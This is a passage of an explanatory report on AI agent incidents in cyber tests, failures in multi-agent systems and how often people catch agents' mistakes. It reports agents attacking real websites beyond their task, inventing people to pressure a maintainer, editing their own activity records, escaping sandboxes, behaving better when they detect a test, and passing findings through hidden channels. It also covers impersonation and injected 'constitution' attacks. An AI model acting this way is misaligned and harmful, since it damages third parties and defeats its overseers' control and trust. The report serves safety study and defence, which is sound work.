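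The effect of unstated limits seems to vary by model. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue, but Mythos 5 needed far more obvious evidence before it stopped. Even so, there is little reason to leave limits unstated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the connection turns out to be open, the first wording is still a valid instruction, while the second is false and may lead the agent to decide that whatever it has reached can't be the real internet. Similarly, the lecturer should tell her travel agent not to use her personal card, rather than tell it that it has no access to the card.

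Late review gave agents time to take more unsanctioned actions and let Anthropic and Irregular keep using a faulty set-up, though it couldn't have caused an agent's first unsanctioned action.

It is harder to separate the effect of the set-up from that of the model. OpenAI (2026) reports that, after a similar misconfiguration at Irregular, one of its models attacked a real website, again because the site had the same name as a fictional target. Two companies' models made the same mistake, which suggests that the set-up was largely responsible. However, only two of the seven models in AISI's test exceeded the task, so the choice of model evidently mattered too.

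Training may explain some of the difference. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulated tests, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, while the same model before this training and several public models didn't misbehave to the same degree. Rewarding cheating can therefore produce this kind of conduct, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did so here. Anthropic looked for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

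### Would an ordinary agent do the same?

AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and can't estimate how likely they are elsewhere. It knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to conduct a cyberattack.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute (not the Mitchell who co-wrote the Hugging Face paper) argues that talk of agents "going rogue" risks hiding the decisions of the people who set up the tests. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American for its article *AI agents went rogue again*. She is more worried about people who deliberately equip capable agents to cause harm.

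Her objection is persuasive about the break-ins, because the agents had been asked to do this kind of thing to other targets. It is less persuasive about the maintainer. AISI never instructed the agent to deceive anyone, but the agent spent considerable effort inventing people to pressure the maintainer.

AISI points out that the configurations it tested aren't commercially available, but according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, invited organisations use Mythos 5 for defensive security work without the filters that protect Fable 5. Anthropic is preparing separate safety practices for them. Their work is the closest real-world equivalent to the tests, and it involves real systems.

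The case for concern among other operators rests on the conditions unrelated to hacking. Many ordinary agents also have open internet access, meet obstacles, work under incomplete instructions and run for hours with nobody watching. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that agents from several developers had repeatedly chosen unauthorised routes when these seemed useful. He argued that companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent this, so their failure to do so suggests that the problem is hard to fix.

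Newer models do better, but it isn't clear how much. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they detect that they are being tested. If they behave better because they detect the test, the improvement may not carry over to real work.

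The lecturer's travel agent has no reason to attack anything, so neither the 30% nor AISI's nine runs in 43 is a sensible estimate for it. But it might do something milder for similar reasons. For example, if the hotel offered a discount only to members of a professional association, the agent might claim that she was a member, and she would probably see only the lower price.

### What both organisations changed

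AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It also announced live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the task, and checks that each exercise can be solved by the intended route. According to iTnews, AISI searched about 40,000 past evaluation records for similar behaviour it might have missed. By October, AISI (2026) had reported extensive work on security, sandboxing and monitoring.

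Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own tests, but has since resumed both. A new classifier monitors its internal evaluations for attempts to escape or unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards must commit to similar monitoring and to sandboxes that are offline by default. They must also state what is in scope and confirm beforehand that the exercise can be solved.

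Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents, which is a minimum requirement for monitors built in response to them. This is weaker evidence that they would catch a different failure, especially since Anthropic's earlier testing hadn't included an exercise that showed signs of being both simulated and real and couldn't be solved within its scope.

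### What investigators and regulators have done

METR's findings would be the best check on these accounts, but its list of updates, whose latest entry is dated 5 November, includes none. Anthropic signed an agreement in September that gives METR access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. AISI announced in August that it also intended to work with METR, but the two were still settling the scope.

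The list may be incomplete, since it also omits METR's review of OpenAI's incident. OpenAI had already published that review by the end of August, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. METR published an assessment of Anthropic's general risk report in October, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe the assessment as relatively lightweight and based only on that report. For now, most of the evidence about the incidents comes from the organisations that ran the tests or built the models.

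The European Commission's AI Office has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered weren't sufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. The requests concern OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July.

Citing a Bloomberg article of 4 December, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could follow in December or January. The European Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies. If the Commission finds that a company broke the AI Act, it can fine the company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

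The Act exempts research, however, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers models still in testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument fails, the Act may protect a business from a released agent but not from the same agent during a test, although the damage would be the same.

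## What goes wrong when agents communicate with other agents?

Some of the agents in AISI's test reused accounts and messages that earlier agents had left online, although nobody had asked them to work together. Other agents exchange messages because their operators want them to. Either way, a supervisor who checks each agent separately can miss a failure that arises from their interaction.

What can go wrong, and who can put it right, depends on how the agents come into contact:

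- One operator's team: the university's travel agent might pass the hotel search to one helper agent and the payment to another. The university can inspect, change or stop all of them.
- Agents with different owners: the travel agent negotiates with the hotel's booking agent. The university can record the conversation, but it can't see the booking agent's instructions or switch it off.
- Agents that nobody meant to connect: two lecturers' agents might keep notes in the same university folder, and each might start acting on the other's notes. Neither lecturer would know that there were any messages to check.

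*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, makes a similar distinction based on who sets the rules. One organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may agree on common rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet, where there is no central authority. At each step, the operator can apply fewer of the useful controls itself. If the lecturer's agent finds the hotel through a booking platform, the platform can set rules for both sides, but probably nobody sets them if the agent uses the chat window on the hotel's own website.

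Contact between agents is easiest to overlook when nobody planned it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents with separate tasks shared findings through a channel nobody had provided, and how staff who saw part of this did not understand its significance.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

Many of the clearest examples come from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), which reports on an experiment in February 2026. Six agents ran around the clock, each with its own virtual machine, email account and memory files, and exchanged messages with people and each other on Discord, a chat service. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers worked with the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The paper describes 11 main cases, most of them failures, and five more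 in which the agents largely behaved as they should.

The cases show that certain failures can happen, but not how often. The software was new and full of faults, the agents had few restrictions, and better models have since replaced the two that were used. People also started most of the agents' actions, so the experiment is weak evidence of how agents behave with each other when no people are involved.

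### Handoffs that lose something

When one agent passes work to another, the recipient gets a message rather than the whole history behind it, so it doesn't see any condition the sender leaves out. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, October 2026) examines this and related problems in more than 2,500 recorded runs of 488 scenarios, including legal work, customer records and auctions.

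Each agent had a sealed workspace with its own documents, tools and private instructions, and worked for a different person or organisation. The agents could reach each other only through a message service. They used recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The researchers compared the agents' messages with logs of what the agents had actually done, and sorted what went wrong into 20 types of failure:

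| Category | Types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and delegation | 5 | An agent never contacts the one that holds what it needs, or passes on a task without one of its conditions |
| Grounding and consistency | 5 | An agent files its work before a reply arrives, or two parties record the same deal differently |
| Verification | 4 | An agent accepts a claim without checking it, or notices a contradiction and does nothing |
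| Conduct and fidelity | 6 | An agent reveals confidential information, claims an approval it never obtained, or colludes with others |

In one scenario, a coordinating agent asked a legal agent whether the company could offer a customer special terms. The legal agent approved the terms with conditions, including a 12-month limit on price protection. The agent in charge of the customer's record needed these conditions, but the coordinator never passed the approval on to it.

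In other runs, the lead agent never asked the other agents for what it needed. One legal report listed an expert's report as "not provided", although the lead agent could have got it by messaging the agent that had it. Whether a lead agent contacted the others depended mostly on whether the task named the documents they held. Seeing the other agents in a directory was often not enough. An instruction such as "ask the finance agent for the travel policy" is therefore likely to work better than a note that other agents are available.

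The legal report with the missing evidence still scored 0.75 out of 1, because the score measured the finished document. An operator who judges a team by its output could easily conclude that the agents were cooperating well.

AI tools did much of the sorting, although people checked the most important findings, and Shekkizhar and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some failures. They also tested most models only in software suited to each model. Their results are good evidence of which failures occur, but not of how the products compare.

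### Errors that spread

A mistake in a message can affect every agent that reads it, not just the work of the agent that made it. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, September 2026), a study from the Chinese technology company Tencent, compares this to an epidemic. An agent occasionally starts something unsafe on its own, and other agents that receive the unsafe work may continue it until somebody corrects or isolates the agents involved.

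In the simplest version of their model, d is the average number of agents that receive unsafe work from one affected agent before it is corrected or isolated, and q is the chance that a recipient carries on with it. Each affected agent then affects, on average, this many others:

R = d × q

If R is below 1, the spread dies out after reaching an average of 1 / (1 − R) agents, counting the first. If R is above 1, it may keep growing. Suppose each affected agent passes its work to three others and 40% of them carry the mistake forward, so R is 1.2. If the operator halves the number of contacts, R falls to 0.6 and an outbreak reaches 2.5 agents on average. Making the original mistake half as common would halve the number of outbreaks but leave each one as large as before.

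These numbers are invented, and the formula treats recipients as independent, which copies of the same model probably aren't.

Wu and colleagues built 20 scenarios, including software releases, refunds and medical messages, to test how readily agents continue unsafe work. They gave each model every scenario in three forms: an ordinary task, a direct request to do something prohibited, and an unfinished prohibited job that another agent appeared to have begun, with only the instruction to continue. A protected log recorded whether the model carried out the prohibited action.

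| Model | Harm on ordinary tasks | Harm on direct requests | Harm after inheriting unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The last three models refused many direct requests but often completed the same harmful job when it looked like work in progress. So an operator can't rely on a test that uses direct harmful requests to predict what an agent will do with a colleague's half-finished work. Qwen's result adds little evidence for this, because Qwen obeyed almost every direct request.

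Each percentage comes from only 20 attempts, one per scenario. A model that did no harm in 20 ordinary tasks could still have a true harm rate of nearly 14%. The unsafe work also came from a model with weakened safeguards, and unsafe work that arises naturally might be more or less persuasive. The experiment tested one handoff at a time, so it didn't show unsafe work spreading through a series of agents.

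It is also weaker evidence of correction than of spread. An agent that did no harm may have recognised the problem, failed or run out of time. In a further test, the researchers gave DeepSeek only part of the unsafe history. It did no harm in any of the 60 runs, but it never completed the job safely. It timed out in 22 and left the other 38 unresolved. A supervisor who counts only harmful actions could mistake a stuck agent for one that has corrected itself.

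In the same test, GLM-5.3-Flash did harm in 6 of the 22 runs where the partial history contained a complete proposed action, and in none of the other 38. This suggests that an agent should hand over its findings and let the recipient work out the next action, although nobody has yet tested that as a defence.

Correcting the agent that made the mistake may not be enough. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that learn and keep memories, points out that a correction can reach one agent while another keeps a rule based on the original error. The sender of the correction may also have no right to change the other agent's memory. If the conference moves by a week, the university can correct the dates in its travel agent's notes and in those of any helpers, but it can only ask the hotel to correct its own notes.

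### Messages treated as authority

Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent may complete a job it would refuse to start because it treats the previous agent's plan as already approved by a person, or because it tends to finish whatever is under way. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but the remedy they propose makes sense in either case. Before an agent acts on inherited work, it should check that the person it now serves has authorised this action, on this target, within these limits.

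Shapira and colleagues describe a more elaborate example in Case 10. A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and store a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added rules that Ash's owner had not approved. Ash followed them. It tried to make other agents shut down, removed people from the server and sent emails without permission. It also shared the document with another agent unprompted.

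Like prompt injection, this worked because the model has to judge from text alone whose instructions to follow. The second agent had even less reason for suspicion, since the link came from a familiar colleague. The case shows how an attack can reach a second agent, but the paper doesn't report that this agent obeyed the document.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a message will stop an action. In one of the software scenarios from Shekkizhar and colleagues, a security agent identified a malicious package and sent "BLOCK", but the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway. If the university's travel office wants a veto over payments, it needs control of the payment system, because an agent that can only send objections may be ignored.

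### Mistaken identity

An agent often has only the name beside a message to identify the sender, whereas people can usually recognise a colleague's voice or face. In Case 8, a researcher posed as the owner of an agent named Ash. Ash noticed the deception in their existing channel because the researcher's account had a new name but the same permanent identifier. When the researcher opened a new private channel under the same false name, Ash accepted the researcher as its owner, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and handed over administrative access.

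Ash had already treated this person as suspicious, but the suspicion didn't carry over to the new conversation. An owner therefore can't rely on an agent that has detected an impostor once to stay on guard. It is more dependable for the software to check the sender's account every time and tell the agent who is writing.

In Case 11, which took place after the two weeks, a researcher again posed as the owner and told Ash that a named but fictional man was planning violence. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list. It also tried to post it on Moltbook, a social network for agents, but an unrelated suspension prevented this. Recipients started asking about the message within minutes, but no one could unsend it. If the man had been real, it would already have begun to damage his reputation.

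Agents can also fail to recognize their own messages. In Case 4, an agent called Flux read its earlier messages in a shared channel and thought a second copy of itself had written them. It began publishing its source code so that the two could compare. Ash correctly diagnosed the confusion but didn't intervene, and Flux resolved it after about six minutes.

In another part of Case 4, a researcher told Ash and Flux to reply to each other's messages. Neither agent had any reason to stop, and they kept going for at least nine days. By then they had used about 60,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process), a small amount for that period. Faster or more expensive agents could cost much more.

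### Agreement mistaken for confirmation

When two agents reach the same conclusion, their agreement may falsely reassure a supervisor if they share a source of error. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. But if their errors all come from a web page they both rely on, both will be wrong 10% of the time, so their shared conclusion is no more reliable than one agent's alone.

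In Case 15 of Shapira and colleagues, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and warning that a thief had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rightly dismissed the email. But they checked the story by asking the Discord account that the thief had supposedly taken, and then treated each other's agreement as further proof. If the warning had been true, the thief would have given the same reassuring answer and the agents would have wrongly dismissed the email.

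The larger study suggests that this isn't limited to two old models. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent, unprompted, went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they didn't fetch the document again or repeat the search. In one run, the only agent with web access tried one tool, was refused, and told the others that it had no access. It never tried its other way to get online, and the team failed a question that a single search would have answered.

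A claim that five agents pass along without checking is no more reliable than the agent that first made it. Adding a sixth agent to "confirm" the claim will cost more and may only make a person more confident in it.

### Agents that bargain

The other side in a negotiation may benefit from making false claims, while a colleague's false claims are usually mistakes. In November 2025, Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* simulated a market with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents trading things like restaurant meals and home improvements. Most models took the first offer they received, so a business could win by answering quickly instead of offering a better deal. GPT-4o took the first offer every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in 93% of cases.

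More choice also made the customers worse off. When the limit on search results rose from 3 to 100, their total benefit (the value of what they bought, less the price) fell from about 1,800 to 600 with Claude Sonnet 4. Some models sent every payment to a business that used prompt injection, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all the manipulation Microsoft tried. Much better models have replaced all of these, so the experiment is now mainly useful as a list of things to test.

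Agents have since traded real goods. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Project Deal* gave employees in its San Francisco office an agent each and $100 to spend. Over one week the agents made 186 deals for the employees' belongings, from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls, and the employees then exchanged the items. The project is good evidence that agents can complete ordinary sales, but weaker evidence of how they handle hostile bargaining, because the buyers and sellers were colleagues, the sums were small and Claude represented everyone.

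The October study is more recent and put agents under more pressure. In one scenario, a buyer's agent needed eight tents, but the merchant's agent insisted that only two were available, although the warehouse had 40. The buyer's agent noticed that a public shipping notice contradicted this and asked about it several times, but then accepted the answer and bought nothing. A person reading the conversation when the agent spotted the contradiction could have saved the purchase.

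In contract negotiations, different terms could have improved 73 of 175 valid agreements for at least one side without making the other worse off. Buyers' agents in the simulated markets also routinely told sellers about their private spending rules. A seller who knows the buyer's limit has little reason to offer a price far below it.

The final contract may show no trace of such a disclosure. In one dispute over a service failure, both agents filed the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten checks on the result. But the supplier's agent had revealed confidential information about the cause of the failure, and it scored only 4 out of 10 for its conduct. The supplier would have had to read the messages to discover this.

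### What can a supervisor do?

A useful message log records who sent each message, who received it, where its claims came from and what the recipient did next. An operator that discovers a false claim can then find the agents that relied on it. The log should be stored where agents can't alter it, since the agent in AISI's test edited the record of its own past activity. An operator also needs records of what its agents did, because it can't tell an honest mistake from a deliberately false statement by reading the messages alone.

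*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further, proposing a system that would store each agent's conclusions and the evidence for them, and would limit or reject changes that rest on weak evidence. This could stop a rumour before it spreads, if the system can distinguish weak evidence from strong. A log alone helps only if someone reads it, and the university's log will not include messages between the hotel's agents.

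Delegated authority should never grow as it passes from one agent to the next. If the lecturer allows her agent to spend €600 on a refundable room, no helper should be able to spend more or book a room that isn't refundable. The software should subtract each payment from one shared budget, because two helpers with separate €600 limits could spend €1,200 between them. If the lecturer withdraws her approval, every permission that depended on it should end too. The payment software has to enforce these rules, because an agent can leave out a written condition when it hands off a task.

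The operator can also reduce d in the formula above by limiting which agents may contact which others. A helper that compares hotels doesn't need to message the one that holds the card. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes ControlValve, a system that permits only certain sequences of calls between agents and gives each agent only the permissions it needs at that point.

Such limits work only if the environments are actually separate. Wu and colleagues examined public software for testing agents and found that in one default setup, two supposedly separate environments could pass information to each other. Turning off the receiving environment's network closed the connection. They tested the connection by leaving new information in one environment and trying to read it from the other, and operators can run the same test. It didn't show that an agent would find such a connection unaided,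 but OpenAI's experience makes that possibility hard to dismiss.

Finally, a person or program has to compare important conclusions with evidence from outside the group. In the October study, agents' work was checked reliably only where the process required it, for example where a program compared two results and rejected them if they differed too much. Building a check into the process is therefore safer than asking the agents to be careful. The check should use the original source, such as the bank's record or the organisers' website, rather than another agent that has read the same messages.

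These controls are sensible responses to the failures, but there is little evidence of how much harm they prevent. Wu and colleagues call for experiments that compare better training alone, better isolation alone, both together, and neither.

### The cost to useful cooperation

Each of these controls can also prevent agents from helping each other. OpenAI stresses that it deliberately trains and deploys agents that communicate about a shared task. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Fortune that collaboration between agents is an industry trend (*OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, 2026). His company hosts message boards for such collaboration.

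Case 9, from February, shows what an operator would lose by forbidding contact between agents. An agent named Doug had learned to download research papers and explained the procedure to another agent, Mira. It failed at first because the website gave Mira a test designed to block automated visitors. The agents compared their set-ups, and an alternative link that Doug suggested worked. Without that contact, their owner would have had to solve the same problem twice.

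In Case 16, a researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When they later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira, without being told to, that the requests looked like an attempt to probe their systems. Mira agreed to stop complying and asked their owner how cautious it should be.

The channel that carried this warning could also have carried the false accusation in Case 11, and a strict filter might have stopped both. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which defences that slowed the spread of malicious instructions also made agents worse at working together. A reasonable compromise is to let agents share observations freely but require new authorisation before an agent acts on them. Mira could then have received Doug's warning at once, but Ash would have had to verify its owner's identity before emailing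 everyone it knew.

Using fewer agents is sometimes the simplest solution. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that teams of four scored lower than pairs across 180 contract negotiations. The lecturer probably doesn't need a team of agents to make a single hotel booking.

### The hotel's booking agent

But she can't avoid the hotel's agent if the hotel takes bookings through it. Suppose the hotel's agent tells her travel agent that only one room is left, that the €580 rate is refundable and that the university has already accepted the hotel's prepayment terms.

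Each claim needs a different check. The lecturer's agent can look for the same room on another booking site, but it may not be able to find out how many are left, so it should treat that claim as sales talk. The refund terms should appear on the payment page and in the written confirmation, because the lecturer may have trouble enforcing them if they appear only in the chat. Only the university can confirm which prepayment terms it has accepted, so the hotel's word doesn't authorize her agent to pay in advance.

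An agent that messages a hotel for a user should open the chat from the hotel's official website. If someone claiming to be the manager then writes from another address with new bank details, the agent should treat the message as coming from a stranger, however well it fits the conversation.

She is wise to put the €600 limit in her request, because agents often overlook limits that appear only on screen. But an agent that knows the limit can reveal it to the hotel, and the price may then settle at €595. She could tell the agent not to disclose the limit, but it might anyway. It is safer to authorise only €540 for the negotiation and have the agent check with her if the hotel won't accept that. The agent then can't reveal or spend the remaining €60.

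Before anyone pays, the two agents should restate the dates, price and cancellation terms so that the software can compare them line by line. In one of the October negotiations, the buyer's agent proposed this without prompting and both sides filed matching records. The software should then compare the agreed terms with the payment page and show the lecturer any difference. A limit of perhaps 20 messages would also stop the agents from negotiating for days over details such as breakfast.

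## Can people catch an agent's mistakes?

Showing the lecturer a difference between the agreed terms and the payment page helps only if she notices it. Most of the controls described so far rely on somebody paying attention at some point, and applying the rule for when to ask requires estimating how often that person will catch a harmful action. In experiments published in 2026, this rate ranged from about 5% to about 60%, depending on the task and on how many prompts the person had already answered.

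### One dangerous command among the prompts

The lowest figure comes from the largest experiment, which Anthropic published in August to support its decision to stop asking for approval by default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

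Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused. Early in a session the rate was about 17%, but after 50 or more prompts it was about 5%. (An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.)

With so many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is about two percentage points. The decline is less certain, because Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the dangerous command late or whether the vendor randomized its position. If the position wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

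The artificial setting is a bigger problem. The testers had no data of their own to lose, and refusing a command might have slowed down a paid job. A developer whose live database was at risk would probably check more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 13.6%. Anthropic also had an interest in a low figure, since it was announcing a product that replaces human approval. The design is simple enough for a company without that interest to repeat.

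It would also help to know how often the testers refused harmless commands. Users of Claude Code refuse about 3% of all permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands about as often, those who had seen 50 prompts were barely distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones.

If people catch 13.6% of harmful actions, then asking them about an action that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being harmful, at 50 cents per question, is worthwhile only if the harm would cost more than about $3,700. If they catch 5%, the harm would have to cost more than $10,000.

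### Approving, rejecting and bypassing

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. Anthropic may be right, but the approval rate alone can't establish this, because most prompts are for routine commands that a careful user would approve too.

Anthropic contrasts this with plans, which users reject 39% of the time. Users evidently don't approve everything by reflex, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a request to list the files in a folder does. A developer may reject a harmless plan because she prefers a different design. The 39% rejection rate is therefore evidence that people engage with plans, but not that they would spot a harmful step in one.

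The figures on bypassing permission prompts are easier to interpret. About 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Some of these users may have been working in a sandbox, where skipping prompts is reasonable, but the rest could not catch mistakes at prompts they never saw.

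Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they decide whether to approve an agent's requests. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, about 48% believed they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

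More than three-quarters of the respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is hard to reconcile with the 13.6%, since a clearly dangerous command ought to attract that kind of attention. People may overrate their own care, or the testers may have cared less than people doing their own work. The survey can't settle this, because it relied on self-reports from people recruited through professional contacts and online communities.

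Salerno and colleagues conclude that products that learn from past approvals can infer preferences users don't have. A user may click "allow" forty times because she is tired or has a deadline. If the software treats those clicks as a preference, it gives the agent standing permission based on her fatigue or haste.

Refusals can be just as hard to interpret. After one developer refused several requests from a coding agent, the agent stopped asking and carried on another way. The developer couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusal. Someone who clicks "Deny" could mean "don't read my password file" or "don't do anything that needs my password", and the button doesn't let them specify which.

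### Judging whether an action fits the task

The lecturer doesn't read shell commands, and her travel agent's prompts would look quite different. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people more like her, none of whom worked in the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar changes and an airport trip. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary, and the other seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading recent bank transactions to help with the trip budget.

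Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven overreaching actions. They blocked most attempts to post publicly that the user was travelling, but 30 of 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight. Yan counted that call as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but many users would presumably welcome it, so some of these approvals were deliberate. Participants also blocked about 6% of the necessary actions.

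Several things likely explain why they did so much better than Anthropic's testers. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the amount or the recipient. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants soon saw one they should refuse. They also made only 18 decisions, in less than two and a half minutes total, which is too few to tire anyone.

Yan also had another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each person saw only about 11 prompts, but the group blocked just 40% of the overreach. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions still came back to them. They approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went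 ahead, a person had explicitly approved 133.

It is unclear why people who wrote rules approved more. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan recruited some participants later for the rules group alone. Either way, an operator shouldn't assume that setting many permissions to "ask" will protect users.

### Checking finished work

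People often check an agent's work only after it finishes, when they have more time than a prompt allows. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people do this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that uses a browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs at once and could edit its plan, take over the browser or ask for changes. Even so, one of nine completed pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten lists of tuna recipes and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In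 the faulty pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items in the basket when there were only two.

The participants found the agent's trace long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter displays. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The displays came with different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process had looked reasonable. But an agent can visit suitable websites in a sensible order and still copy down the wrong price.

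The third study compared the ordinary display with a version of the full trace that had the checklist built in and every item linked to the relevant text and screenshot. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

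The difference in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. The new display made participants faster and more confident, but the published averages imply that they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display.

Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have made the results more similar. Still, the rise in confidence is worrying, because a supervisor who feels sure has less reason to check again.

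*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 people checked code written by an agent. Each completed six short programming tasks, two of which contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. In 79% of the failed attempts, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

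Few of the failures came from a lack of effort. In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants went beyond the required checks, but much of this extra work couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, the program ignored refunds that it should have subtracted from a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal the fault. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it immediately, because the balance should be zero.

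In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect in 35 attempts, about half, and recognised what it meant in 30 of those. The paper nonetheless concludes that participants never produced this evidence. Its figures show that the main difficulty was thinking of the right test, though a few people saw the evidence and missed its significance.

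Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing which of their earlier solutions were faulty.

### Why attention and skill fade

The four experiments differ in many ways, but the lowest catch rate comes from the one in which mistakes were rarest.

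| Study | What people had to catch | How common it was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A dangerous command in a permission prompt | Once per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A hidden defect in code | 2 tasks in 6 | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | A wrong answer from a browsing agent | 4 answers in 8 | 54% |
| Yan, approving every action | An action outside the task | 7 actions in 18 | 59.6% |

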